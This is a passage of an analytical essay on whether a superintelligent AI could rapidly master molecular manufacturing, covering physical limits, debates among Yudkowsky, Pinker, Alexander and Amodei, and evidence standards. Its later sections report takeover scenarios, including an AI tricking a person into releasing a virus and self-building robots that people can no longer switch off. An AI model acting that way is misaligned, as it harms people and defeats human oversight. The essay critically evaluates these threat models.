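Physics also leaves a great deal of room above the brain. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of memory. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T, that means giving off heat of at least:

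E = kT ln 2

At 300 K this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a device running on the brain's 20 watts could erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Common estimates of what the brain does are far lower. It has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. If each passes on about one signal per second, the total is 10¹⁴ signals per second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. An arithmetic operation is not the same as an erasure, but even if each operation needed 10,000 erasures, the total would be about one 700th of what Landauer's limit allows. The true ceiling may be higher, because the limit applies only to erasing. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer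 could in principle avoid nearly all erasure by working in steps that it can run backwards.

A high physical limit does not show that anyone will come near it. Physicists have known since 1905 that nothing can outrun light, which travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second. The fastest people have ever travelled is about 11 kilometres per second, on the way back from the Moon in 1969. Propellant, engines and money limit how fast spacecraft go, and the speed of light has almost no effect.

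Computers are in a similar position. In 2012, a group in Lyon measured the heat from erasing a single bit, stored in the position of a tiny glass bead held by a laser. The heat came close to Landauer's limit only when the erasure took tens of seconds, and faster erasure used more energy. Practical chips have to be fast, and they need voltages high enough to keep heat from flipping their bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as the chips of the time, which would be a large gain but still well short of the efficiency that Landauer's limit allows.

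More computation does not necessarily mean better thought. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Landauer's limit shows that the brain is not already as good as physics allows, but it does not show how to arrange the extra computation to make discoveries.

### *That Alien Message*

Even a mind with unlimited computing power needs data, but Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *That Alien Message* that it would need far less than people suppose. He imagines an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards. The stars begin to flicker, one star per second, and each flicker carries one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when people have received some four million bits. Ten years later a second batch arrives, and others follow. Researchers gradually work out that each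 batch is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional world, and they infer how those objects move by comparing the pictures.

The people on this Earth, who stand for an AI, turn out to live in a computer simulation run by rather dim aliens, who stand for us. The people think so fast that three alien days last half a billion years for them. They persuade the aliens to connect them to the alien internet, solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and order proteins from laboratories. Then they pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by post. The proteins assemble themselves into simple machines, which build better ones.

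Yudkowsky concludes that human scientists, including Einstein, have come nowhere near using their data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from about a million. A single webcam picture contains millions of bits. He accepts that the amount of data limits what can be inferred, but thinks people wrongly assume that this limit must be close to what they are used to.

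The falling apple is a bad example for Yudkowsky, because no webcam could show the difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's. At 30 frames per second, an apple falls about 2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. General relativity's corrections to Newton's theory near the Earth are around one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom. The frames would give a superintelligence no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, or to many others that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky says only that the theory would be "under direct consideration", and it might be. But astronomers needed decades of precise measurements of Mercury's orbit to get from a list of candidates to the right one. Titotal, the physicist who wrote the history of the diamond project, also rejected the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from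 a falling apple?* (2023).

Yudkowsky himself states the principle behind this objection, which is that a bit carries no information about anything uncorrelated with it. For instance, a designer of molecular tools needs to know how often a new tool will tear an atom out of a silicon surface, and millions of hours of webcam footage may contain almost no information about that.

The theoretical limit also leaves out the computation needed to reach it. To extract everything the data contain, a mind would have to consider every hypothesis that a computer could express, giving more weight to simpler ones. Yudkowsky points out that this procedure, called Solomonoff induction, needs infinite computing power. He adds that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to using its data efficiently.

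Much of the people's advantage in the story comes from speed. They think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, so an experiment that an alien left running overnight would last more than 80 million years for them. At that ratio, nearly all the delay in any project comes from waiting for the physical world. The people still rely on experiments, because they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the results than the aliens had. Their own proteins then work without any failed prototypes, which critics doubt is possible.

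The more modest part of the argument is sound. Scientists leave a good deal unused in the data they have, and AlphaFold showed how much an AI could learn from protein structures that experimenters had collected over half a century.

### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and offered written arguments instead. In one passage, which Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and is inherently "limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation."

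The two men had disagreed before. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson recalls a 2022 correspondence in which Pinker and several other sceptics were more impressed by the language model GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One blunder was failing to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

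Alexander thinks the argument for superintelligence needs only the simple observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He agrees that improvement must eventually level off, but he sees no reason to expect that to happen just short of human ability. He answers the objection that intelligence is not one thing by arguing that AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at poetry, forecasting and planning. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He also cites a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues (not the Garfinkel who debated Drexler), which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human because a thing can be tall and thin or short and fat, even though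 a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

This is a strong reply to Pinker's point about different kinds of problem. Sceptics have repeatedly named tasks that language models could not do, and the next model has then done them. But none of these examples addresses his point about observation. Knowing that a cruise ship is bigger than a person is not enough to work out how long it will take to cross the Atlantic. Similarly, someone can agree that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than any human and still not know how many experiments it would need to build an assembler.

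Pinker's wording is also too strong if he means that all new knowledge requires new observations. Mathematicians learn things by thought alone, and scientists often find something new in old measurements. The disagreement that matters for nanotechnology is about how many new observations a project needs, how long each one takes, and how much a better mind can reduce both.

Pinker returned to the subject in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The scenario assumes that a superior mind can build an enormous amount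 of physical industry very quickly, without relying on molecular machines. Comparing GPT models cannot show that this is possible.

### Where more thought helps most

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), a Korea Times column by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues that intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear, because quick corrections stop small errors from building up. Its examples are mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. The column argues that intelligence helps least where feedback is slow, as in curing cancer, because researchers have to wait years for living bodies to respond.

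His main example is the Manhattan Project. Few laboratories have ever had as much talent as Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb. But the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. As Mukunda notes, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to make the bomb but could not have made it alone.

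Cost shares are an imperfect guide to the value of thought. Without the 4 percent, the other 96 percent of the spending would have produced a large stock of uranium and plutonium but no bomb. The trouble with plutonium is better evidence for Mukunda's rule. The physicists had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they tested the first samples from a reactor, which gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples they had studied before. The gun would have been too slow, and the bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. The laboratory had to reorganize around a different design, and it learned this only once a reactor had made enough plutonium to test.

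Better ideas can also reduce the physical work, which supports the advocates' case. One of the main wartime methods for enriching uranium was to push a uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. Modern centrifuges do the same job with about a fiftieth of the electricity. American engineers tried centrifuges during the war but gave up on them. A much cleverer team might have got them working and saved a large part of the 80 percent. But developing a good centrifuge after the war took years of workshop trials, so the saving depended on physical experiments as well as better ideas.

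Mukunda also expects the returns to intelligence to fall over time, because people solve the easier problems first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that the number of researchers it takes to double the density of computer chips has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. An advocate can point out that density kept doubling because companies hired the extra researchers, and that AI might supply researchers by the million. If the difficulty kept rising at the same rate, a thousandfold increase in researchers would sustain the pace for about another century. But long before then, the parts of a chip would have to be smaller than atoms, so in this case a physical limit would end the progress before a shortage of intelligence did.

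### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is one of the most prominent believers in what AI could achieve, but his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes much the same constraints. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force, for example, needs both pilots and planes, and more pilots are of little use once the planes run out. He applies this idea to intelligence, asking how much each increase would achieve and what else would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful.

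His answers cover most of the obstacles that critics raise. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and he is not sure that a superintelligence could do much better. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow progress. Some physical limits, such as the speed of light, are absolute.

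Amodei thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around all of these limits except the laws of physics. An AI could invent faster ways to experiment, run many experiments at once or build new instruments. He therefore expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but he rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days.

Mukunda reports that other researchers at Anthropic have applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to a world of self-improving AI. If a fraction w of a project's time goes on physical work that nobody can speed up, and thinking becomes s times as fast, then the whole project speeds up by:

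1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

The table gives the result for a few illustrative values.

| Share of time on physical work | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

If physical work takes up half of a project's time, even an infinitely fast mind can only double the project's speed. Amodei forecasts a tenfold acceleration in biology, so all the remaining physical work would have to fit into a tenth of the time a project takes now. Where it takes longer than that today, AI would have to get by with fewer experiments or run them faster. That would be hard in biology, where researchers wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. A tenfold acceleration may still be possible, because much of the time in a research project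 is spent deciding what to do, raising money and repeating experiments that failed through carelessness.

The same calculation applies to molecular machines. In 2013, Robin Hanson's lower guess was that they were about a century away. If a tenth of that century were spent on experiments that had to be done in sequence, an AI that thought instantly would still need ten years. If the share were 1 percent, it would need one year, and the advocates would be close to right. Nobody knows the share, because nobody has a detailed plan for the work.

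New instruments can change how much intelligence can add. *Without a theory of intelligence* (Kelly, 2026) describes the history of science as a series of benefits from new tools. The microscope led to the germ theory of disease, and the telescope helped physicists find the laws of motion. Someone had to think of the microscope, which supports Amodei's view, but thinking about disease had not revealed bacteria before people could see them, which supports Pinker's.

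### What AI had achieved in mathematics by late 2026

Mathematics is the best place to see what extra intelligence can do on its own, because mathematicians need no laboratory. Progress there has been very fast. According to a *Nature* report quoted in The AI Philosopher's *AI May Know Everything But Should We Trust Its Advice?*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of moving fluids, can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI said its models took 88 hours.

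Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, his employer Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing, and many people consider it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected it to remain unproved until 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

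Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. He gave no readable version, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. The day after the announcement, two independent groups, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

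These results do not all have the same standing:

| Claim | Checks so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean, and the endorsement of two independent groups | A readable proof, publication and general acceptance |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader version | Lean, according to Alpöge | Independent endorsement, publication and general acceptance |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | A preprint from OpenAI | Acceptance as a prize solution |

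OpenAI's result applies to a version of the problem where an outside force pushes on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official statement of the problem allows certain smooth forces, but many mathematicians would most like to know what happens without one. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the institute will not consider a prize for the Riemann hypothesis until at least two years after publication.

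The Riemann proof also combined human and AI work. Alpöge chose the general approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and found a substitute for a technique that does not work for whole numbers. Claude supplied crucial steps near the end, where Alpöge says it "far outpaced me". He admits he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

If the endorsements hold up, this is strong evidence that AI can exceed the best humans at one of the hardest kinds of thinking. It makes superintelligence more believable than the brain alone could. But it gives almost no evidence about control over matter, since the Riemann hypothesis, as International Business Times points out, has no immediate practical applications.

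### What AI had achieved in the laboratory

Results that depend on physical work look much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over several weeks in the summer of 2025, they all attempted the same laboratory tasks, one group with AI models and the internet and the other with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. Fewer than ten people in each group finished, however, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

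In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The credit is disputed. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude's help was still useful, but it depended on years of other people's laboratory work, which makes it a poor example of thought replacing experiment.

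The contrast between the theorems and the laboratory results fits Mukunda's rule. An AI that writes a proof in Lean can find out at once whether a step is valid, then try again thousands of times a day at little cost. Nobody in a laboratory can check a culture of cells that quickly or that often. Fast checking also makes an AI easier to train, because its developers can reward it automatically for every correct proof.

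But this comparison is unfair. The laboratory trial used AI models from mid-2025, more than a year older than those behind the theorems, and AI improved a great deal in between. The trial also measured how well beginners performed with an AI's advice, while specialists produced the theorems using the most powerful systems available. A fairer test would give a late-2026 model to experienced scientists with a well-equipped laboratory and compare their progress with that of a similar team without the model. The enzyme work is closer to this test, but it had no comparison group.

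The gap may also narrow because companies are building automated laboratories, which would let an AI run more experiments per day and so get more of the feedback that made progress in mathematics so fast. Mukunda's point about living bodies would still apply to medicine, where researchers must wait five years to measure a five-year survival rate.

Molecular machines support the advocates' case better than medicine does. A bond between two atoms forms in far less than a millionth of a second, so researchers do not have to wait for anything to grow or heal. Repeated imaging and single-use tools slowed the mechanosynthesis experiments of 2026. An AI that designed a faster microscope or a reloadable tool could shorten every later experiment. But it would first have to get the new equipment built and working, and Moriarty's team had failed on diamond because of trouble with a microscope tip.

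## What counts as specific evidence for feasibility

Sceptics want evidence about a particular machine, such as a molecular factory, before they spend much time on its consequences. Advocates reply that it may be too late to prepare by the time such evidence exists.

### From "not impossible" to "expected"

In 2007, Richard Jones adopted Dale Carrico's phrase "superlative technology discourse" to criticize a way of talking about technology. His *We will have the power of the gods* describes such talk as starting from a real technology, skipping what it might do in the next few years and going straight to the most radical version. According to Carrico's *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), futurists make this jump by reasoning that because people keep gaining control over matter, whatever is logically possible and desirable will eventually become practically possible.

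Carrico thinks this draws attention away from ordinary problems. In his view, concern about secure software becomes a project to build a friendly superintelligence, concern about healthcare becomes a plan to abolish death, and concern about poverty becomes a promise of abundance through nanotechnology.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann found the same jump in how people use the word "if". As Jones explains in *Against nanoethics*, someone begins with "if molecular nanotechnology is possible", adds that we would then have to prepare for global abundance, and treats the second half as a reason to act now. Suppose, for illustration, that molecular factories have a 5 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and, if they arrive, an 80 percent chance of overturning the economy. The chance of both is 4 percent, but someone who forgets the "if" will plan as though it were 80 percent.

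Jones also feared that people who expected nanofactories soon would lose interest in humbler work, such as making cheap solar cells. A reader replied that people buy computers every year even though they know better ones are coming. The reader seems to have been right about solar cells, because panels have since become more than 90 percent cheaper.

Much of Carrico's criticism concerns the futurists' motives. If a group badly wants something to be true, that is a reason to check its claims more carefully, but it does not make them false. Carrico also wrote that growing computer power was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI soon than a growing pile of sand or abacuses. He was right that extra chips alone guarantee nothing, but the comparison was wrong, because more computing power has since been one of the main causes of progress in AI, which now produces proofs that mathematicians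 had sought for generations.

The word "superlative" also classifies technologies by how much change they would bring, regardless of how good the evidence for them is. When readers asked Jones to define it, he said that it implied a radical break with the present, such as a nanofactory that ends scarcity. A new power grid made of carbon nanotubes would not qualify, although nobody had built one of those either.

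### Roko's reply

In *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism* (2007), Jones quotes a reply from a blogger called Roko, who said that Jones and Carrico wanted people to think only about things that were nearly certain and would happen soon. Roko wanted people to "at least take the idea" of advanced nanotechnology or human-level AI "as a serious possibility", not as a certainty. He had already argued, in a comment on an earlier post by Jones, that some technologies might go straight from the fringe to reality. Anyone who waited for certainty might then respond too late, so he thought even a small chance was worth some thought.

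Jones answered that transhumanists had too little imagination, because they kept to a single vision of the future. He agreed with Nordmann that philosophers can learn from improbable scenarios without believing them. For example, economists might learn from imagining a world where a nanofactory can make any object from a design.

Roko and Jones disagree less than their tone suggests, since Roko was asking for attention and Jones was objecting to belief. A small chance can justify attention without justifying belief. But "serious possibility" is a vague phrase. In 1951, American intelligence analysts used it for the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

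Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. Jones quotes Don Eigler, who led the work with xenon atoms at IBM, as saying that every practising scientist he knew considered Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Eigler knew more than almost anyone about moving atoms, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he was reporting what scientists he knew thought, and he does not identify an error in Drexler's calculations here.

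### Five grades of evidence

It is more useful to ask what people have shown about a technology than whether it is "serious" or "superlative". The evidence can be graded from weakest to strongest:

1. **No known law against it.** Nobody has found a conflict with physics.
2. **A checked calculation.** Independent specialists have examined a particular design and agree that it should work.
3. **A working component.** Someone has built and tested a part that the technology cannot do without.
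4. **A working whole.** The complete machine has done its job at least once.
5. **A repeatable and affordable process.** People can make or run the machine reliably, at a price somebody will pay.

Each kind of evidence rules out a different kind of failure. A calculation can reveal a flaw in the design, a working component can reveal an error in the calculation, and a complete working machine shows that its parts do not interfere with each other. But a working machine may still cost too much. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) recalls seeing men walk on the Moon, "with little to come of it".

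The evidence for a technology does not have to come in order. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. A working machine can make up for a missing calculation, but not the other way around.

In late 2026, the evidence for the two technologies looks like this:

| Evidence | Molecular factory | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
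| No known law against it | Yes | Yes |
| Checked calculation | Only for some parts, such as the thermal motion of an arm's tip | No |
| Working component | Tools that place or remove atoms at low temperature, but no motor, bearing or intake valve | AI systems that outdo the best humans at particular kinds of intellectual work |
| Working whole | No | No |
| Repeatable and affordable process | No | No |

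There is no checked calculation for superintelligence because nobody has a theory that predicts what an AI system will be able to do. Developers can estimate fairly well how much better a larger language model will be at predicting text, but not which new tasks it will be able to do. They have made progress mainly by building and testing systems, whereas advocates of molecular factories have spent decades on calculations and built very little.

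Superintelligence is closer to a complete working system than nanotechnology is, although the two columns look similar. The methods that produced an AI good at mathematics also produced AIs good at programming and translation, so progress on one kind of work is some evidence about others. In nanotechnology, a tool that places carbon atoms on silicon is hardly any evidence that someone could build a valve that keeps out water. Still, a superintelligence would have to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and AI has done much less in laboratories than in mathematics.

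Advocates also need a third claim, that a superintelligence could design a molecular factory and get it built quickly. No known physical law forbids this, but nobody has calculated how long it would take. The nearest thing to a working component is software that designs proteins, and about half of its designs fail in the laboratory. The evidence for the two technologies combined is therefore weaker than the evidence for either alone.

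### How the standard would have judged past claims

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He had good reason to doubt the method he knew. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. A proton with half a million electronvolts of energy released about 17 million when it split a nucleus, a 34-fold gain. But fewer than one proton in a million split a nucleus, and the energy put into the others was wasted.

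Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reactions would multiply without a machine to drive them. He applied for a patent in 1934 but did not know which element would work. After years of unsuccessful tests, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to suggest withdrawing the patent. He did not yet know that chemists in Berlin had just found the first signs that uranium nuclei split. Four years later, he was on the team that ran the first nuclear reactor.

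In 1933, physicists knew that atomic nuclei contained enormous energy, but nobody had a working design for releasing it on a useful scale. On the graded list, atomic power would have counted as permitted but otherwise unsupported. Rutherford went further and concluded from the failure of one method that all methods would fail. Advocates can fairly point out that a technology with almost no evidence in its favour became a working machine within a decade. Sceptics can reply that the decisive step was an experimental surprise that Szilard had not predicted, even though he was looking for something like it.

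The astronomer Simon Newcomb had better evidence available when he dismissed flight in 1901. He argued that a machine able to carry even one man through the air at will would need some new metal or some new force. Part of his reasoning was that weight grows faster than wing area, which also limits the size of birds. But engineers can change a flyer's shape and structure as well as its size. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had 47 square metres of thin fabric wing, so each square metre carried about 7 kilograms, less than a goose's wing carries per square metre.

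By 1896, Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides, and an unmanned steam-powered model built by Samuel Langley had flown about a kilometre. These were working components, and anyone who applied the graded list would have taken flight more seriously than Newcomb did. However, Langley's full-sized machine crashed twice in 1903. The failure of this serious attempt was a poor guide to the next, since the Wrights flew nine days after the second crash.

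Enthusiasts have also misjudged the evidence. Drexler told a US Senate hearing in 1992 that large-scale applications of molecular nanotechnology within 15 years would not be surprising. The wording was cautious, but there were no such applications by 2007. Ray Kurzweil was bolder, and in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* he expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025. According to *We will have the power of the gods*, he also said in 2007 that people would be able to overcome the major fatal diseases within 10 to 15 years. In 2022, heart disease and cancer were still the two leading causes of death in the United States. When these forecasts were made, the evidence for molecular nanotechnology consisted of calculations for some of its parts and a few experiments with single atoms, which could not support a date.

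Nordmann's own example shows that a sceptic can be right about a date and still underestimate a technology. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a brain link, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters a minute. Enthusiasts extrapolated that these links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate too hard on sending each bit, and that removing this limit would take far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to brain processes.

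He was right about 2020, when the best published results were below 20 words per minute. But in 2023, two teams in California reported 62 and 78 words per minute, up to about half the speed of normal conversation. They recorded the brain signals of paralysed women who were trying to speak, so the women did not have to spell out words letter by letter. The researchers got around the obstacle without understanding thought in general.

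### Why these cases give no base rate

The graded list does fairly well on these examples, but anyone can make a rule fit a few cases whose outcomes are already known. The examples also don't show how often sceptics or enthusiasts are right. People remember Rutherford's and Newcomb's dismissals because atomic power and aeroplanes exist, while hardly anyone collects correct dismissals of inventions that never worked.

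If sceptics dismiss 1,000 proposals and 990 of them fail, the sceptics are right 99 percent of the time, but a book that quoted only their ten mistakes would make them look foolish. A book that quoted only failed forecasts would be just as unfair to enthusiasts.

Jones faced this problem when he argued that forecasting has a dismal record. He cited six projections of oil prices from authoritative sources, published between 1997 and 2001, which clustered around $18 a barrel for 2007. The price that year averaged about $70. A reader replied that most forecasters are poor but a few are excellent, and named the investor Jim Rogers, who had foreseen a boom in commodities. But if 1,000 people tossed a coin each year to predict whether a price would rise or fall, about one would probably be right ten years in a row. To show that Rogers had skill, someone would have to choose him before his forecasts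 came true and then count his later successes and failures.

A real base rate would require a complete list of feasibility claims from some period, compiled without regard to how they turned out, with a clear definition and a deadline for each. Even then, people would disagree about which claims are comparable to the assembler. Machines considered feasible only because no known law forbids them probably have a much lower success rate than machines with a working component and a large budget.

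### Chains and alternatives

Without a base rate, people often estimate the chance of each part of a claim and combine the results. If every step in a plan has to succeed, the chance of the whole is the product of the chances of the steps:

chance of the chain = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Each chance must assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. If there are several independent routes and only one has to work, the chance of success is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

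chance of at least one route = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃) × …

The table shows how differently the two formulas behave.

| Chance of each step or route | Five steps, all must succeed | Three routes, one must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 49% |
| 50% | 3% | 88% |
| 80% | 33% | 99% |
| 95% | 77% | 99.99% |

A conclusion that depends on five steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If any one of three routes would be enough to reach it, its odds can be nearly even although each route is unlikely. The advocates' argument from the lawfulness of nature also has five steps, but the first two are close to certain. A person who gave each of the other three a 50 percent chance would therefore put the conclusion at about one in eight, rather than the one in 32 that would result from giving all five steps 50 percent.

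Both formulas are easy to misuse. A critic can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest chance. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A planner may also be able to repeat a failed step. If each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance of success, allowing three independent attempts at each raises the chance of completing the chain from 3 percent to 51 percent.

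An advocate can make the opposite mistake by counting routes as independent when the same obstacle would block them all. Three independent routes that each have a 20 percent chance of working give a 49 percent chance that at least one works. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that slow experiments would stop all three, and that otherwise each has an independent 40 percent chance. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 39 percent. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 20 percent.

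### Does the danger from AI depend on nanotechnology?

Much of the public debate in September 2026 was about how AI could cause a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, admitted that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. Brown (2026) asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN report that Scripps News republished on 17 September. None of the main answers required molecular nanotechnology.

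Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested that a superintelligent AI might trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. He pointed out that people already ask AI models which laboratory experiments to run. Nate Soares thought an AI might instead make new life forms in an automated laboratory. He also worried about robots that could build energy plants, factories and more robots until people could no longer switch the system off.

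Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, compared building a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. He argued that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too. He also said that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but controls on materials and ordinary law enforcement have kept the weapons rare.

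In Xing's Lego comparison, every step in a chain must succeed. This is a strong objection if an AI gets only one attempt and a weaker one if it can test and repeat each step, although repeated laboratory work gives people more chances to notice. His point about chemical weapons is better, because it shows that knowing a design and getting the materials are separate problems. Larsen tries to avoid the second problem with a scenario that uses a person who already has access to a laboratory. He said he could very easily imagine this, but people can easily imagine things that would fail in practice.

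The evidence differs by route. Natural epidemics show that a microbe can kill a large share of a population, and researchers can already build working viruses from genetic sequences, so a dangerous engineered virus has much better support than a molecular factory. But no known epidemic has wiped out humanity, so the evidence is weaker for extinction than for a terrible disaster. Robots that copy themselves without human help have less support than engineered viruses. Brown notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling a humanoid robot, which is an easier goal than having robots build each other.

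Nuclear weapons exist and work, but an AI would have to gain control of them or persuade people to use them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. She added that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had entered on a USB drive. This example counts slightly against her point, because it shows that people can carry an attack into an offline facility. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND Corporation researchers concluded in 2025 that strict safeguards then prevented AI from causing nuclear weapons to be used. They warned that this could change if AI became part of the decision to launch.

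Advocates are therefore right that the danger from AI does not depend on nanotechnology. If a molecular factory were one of three independent routes with a 20 percent chance each, ruling it out would reduce the chance that at least one works from 49 to 36 percent, so evidence against nanotechnology still matters to anyone who counted it among the routes. All the routes also depend on an AI that is capable enough, has aims that conflict with human survival and can act before people stop it. If the chance of such an AI were 50 percent, the total would fall from 36 to 18 percent.

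### "Some other way"

Soares doesn't think the details of the scenarios matter. He expects a self-improving AI to find methods humans can't imagine, and told CNN that he worries about one that "can start from almost nothing". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point in an interview quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, saying that chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out would probably not give all the right answers.

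Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", and Khlaaf objected that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Their complaint is fair in one respect, since nobody can rule out methods that nobody has thought of. But a claim that cannot be disproved can still become less probable. Suppose someone gives each of three named routes a 20 percent chance of working, and all unnamed routes together another 20 percent. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one route works is 59 percent. If researchers then ruled out all three named routes, that estimate should fall to 20 percent. Someone whose estimate did not fall at all was not relying on the named routes.

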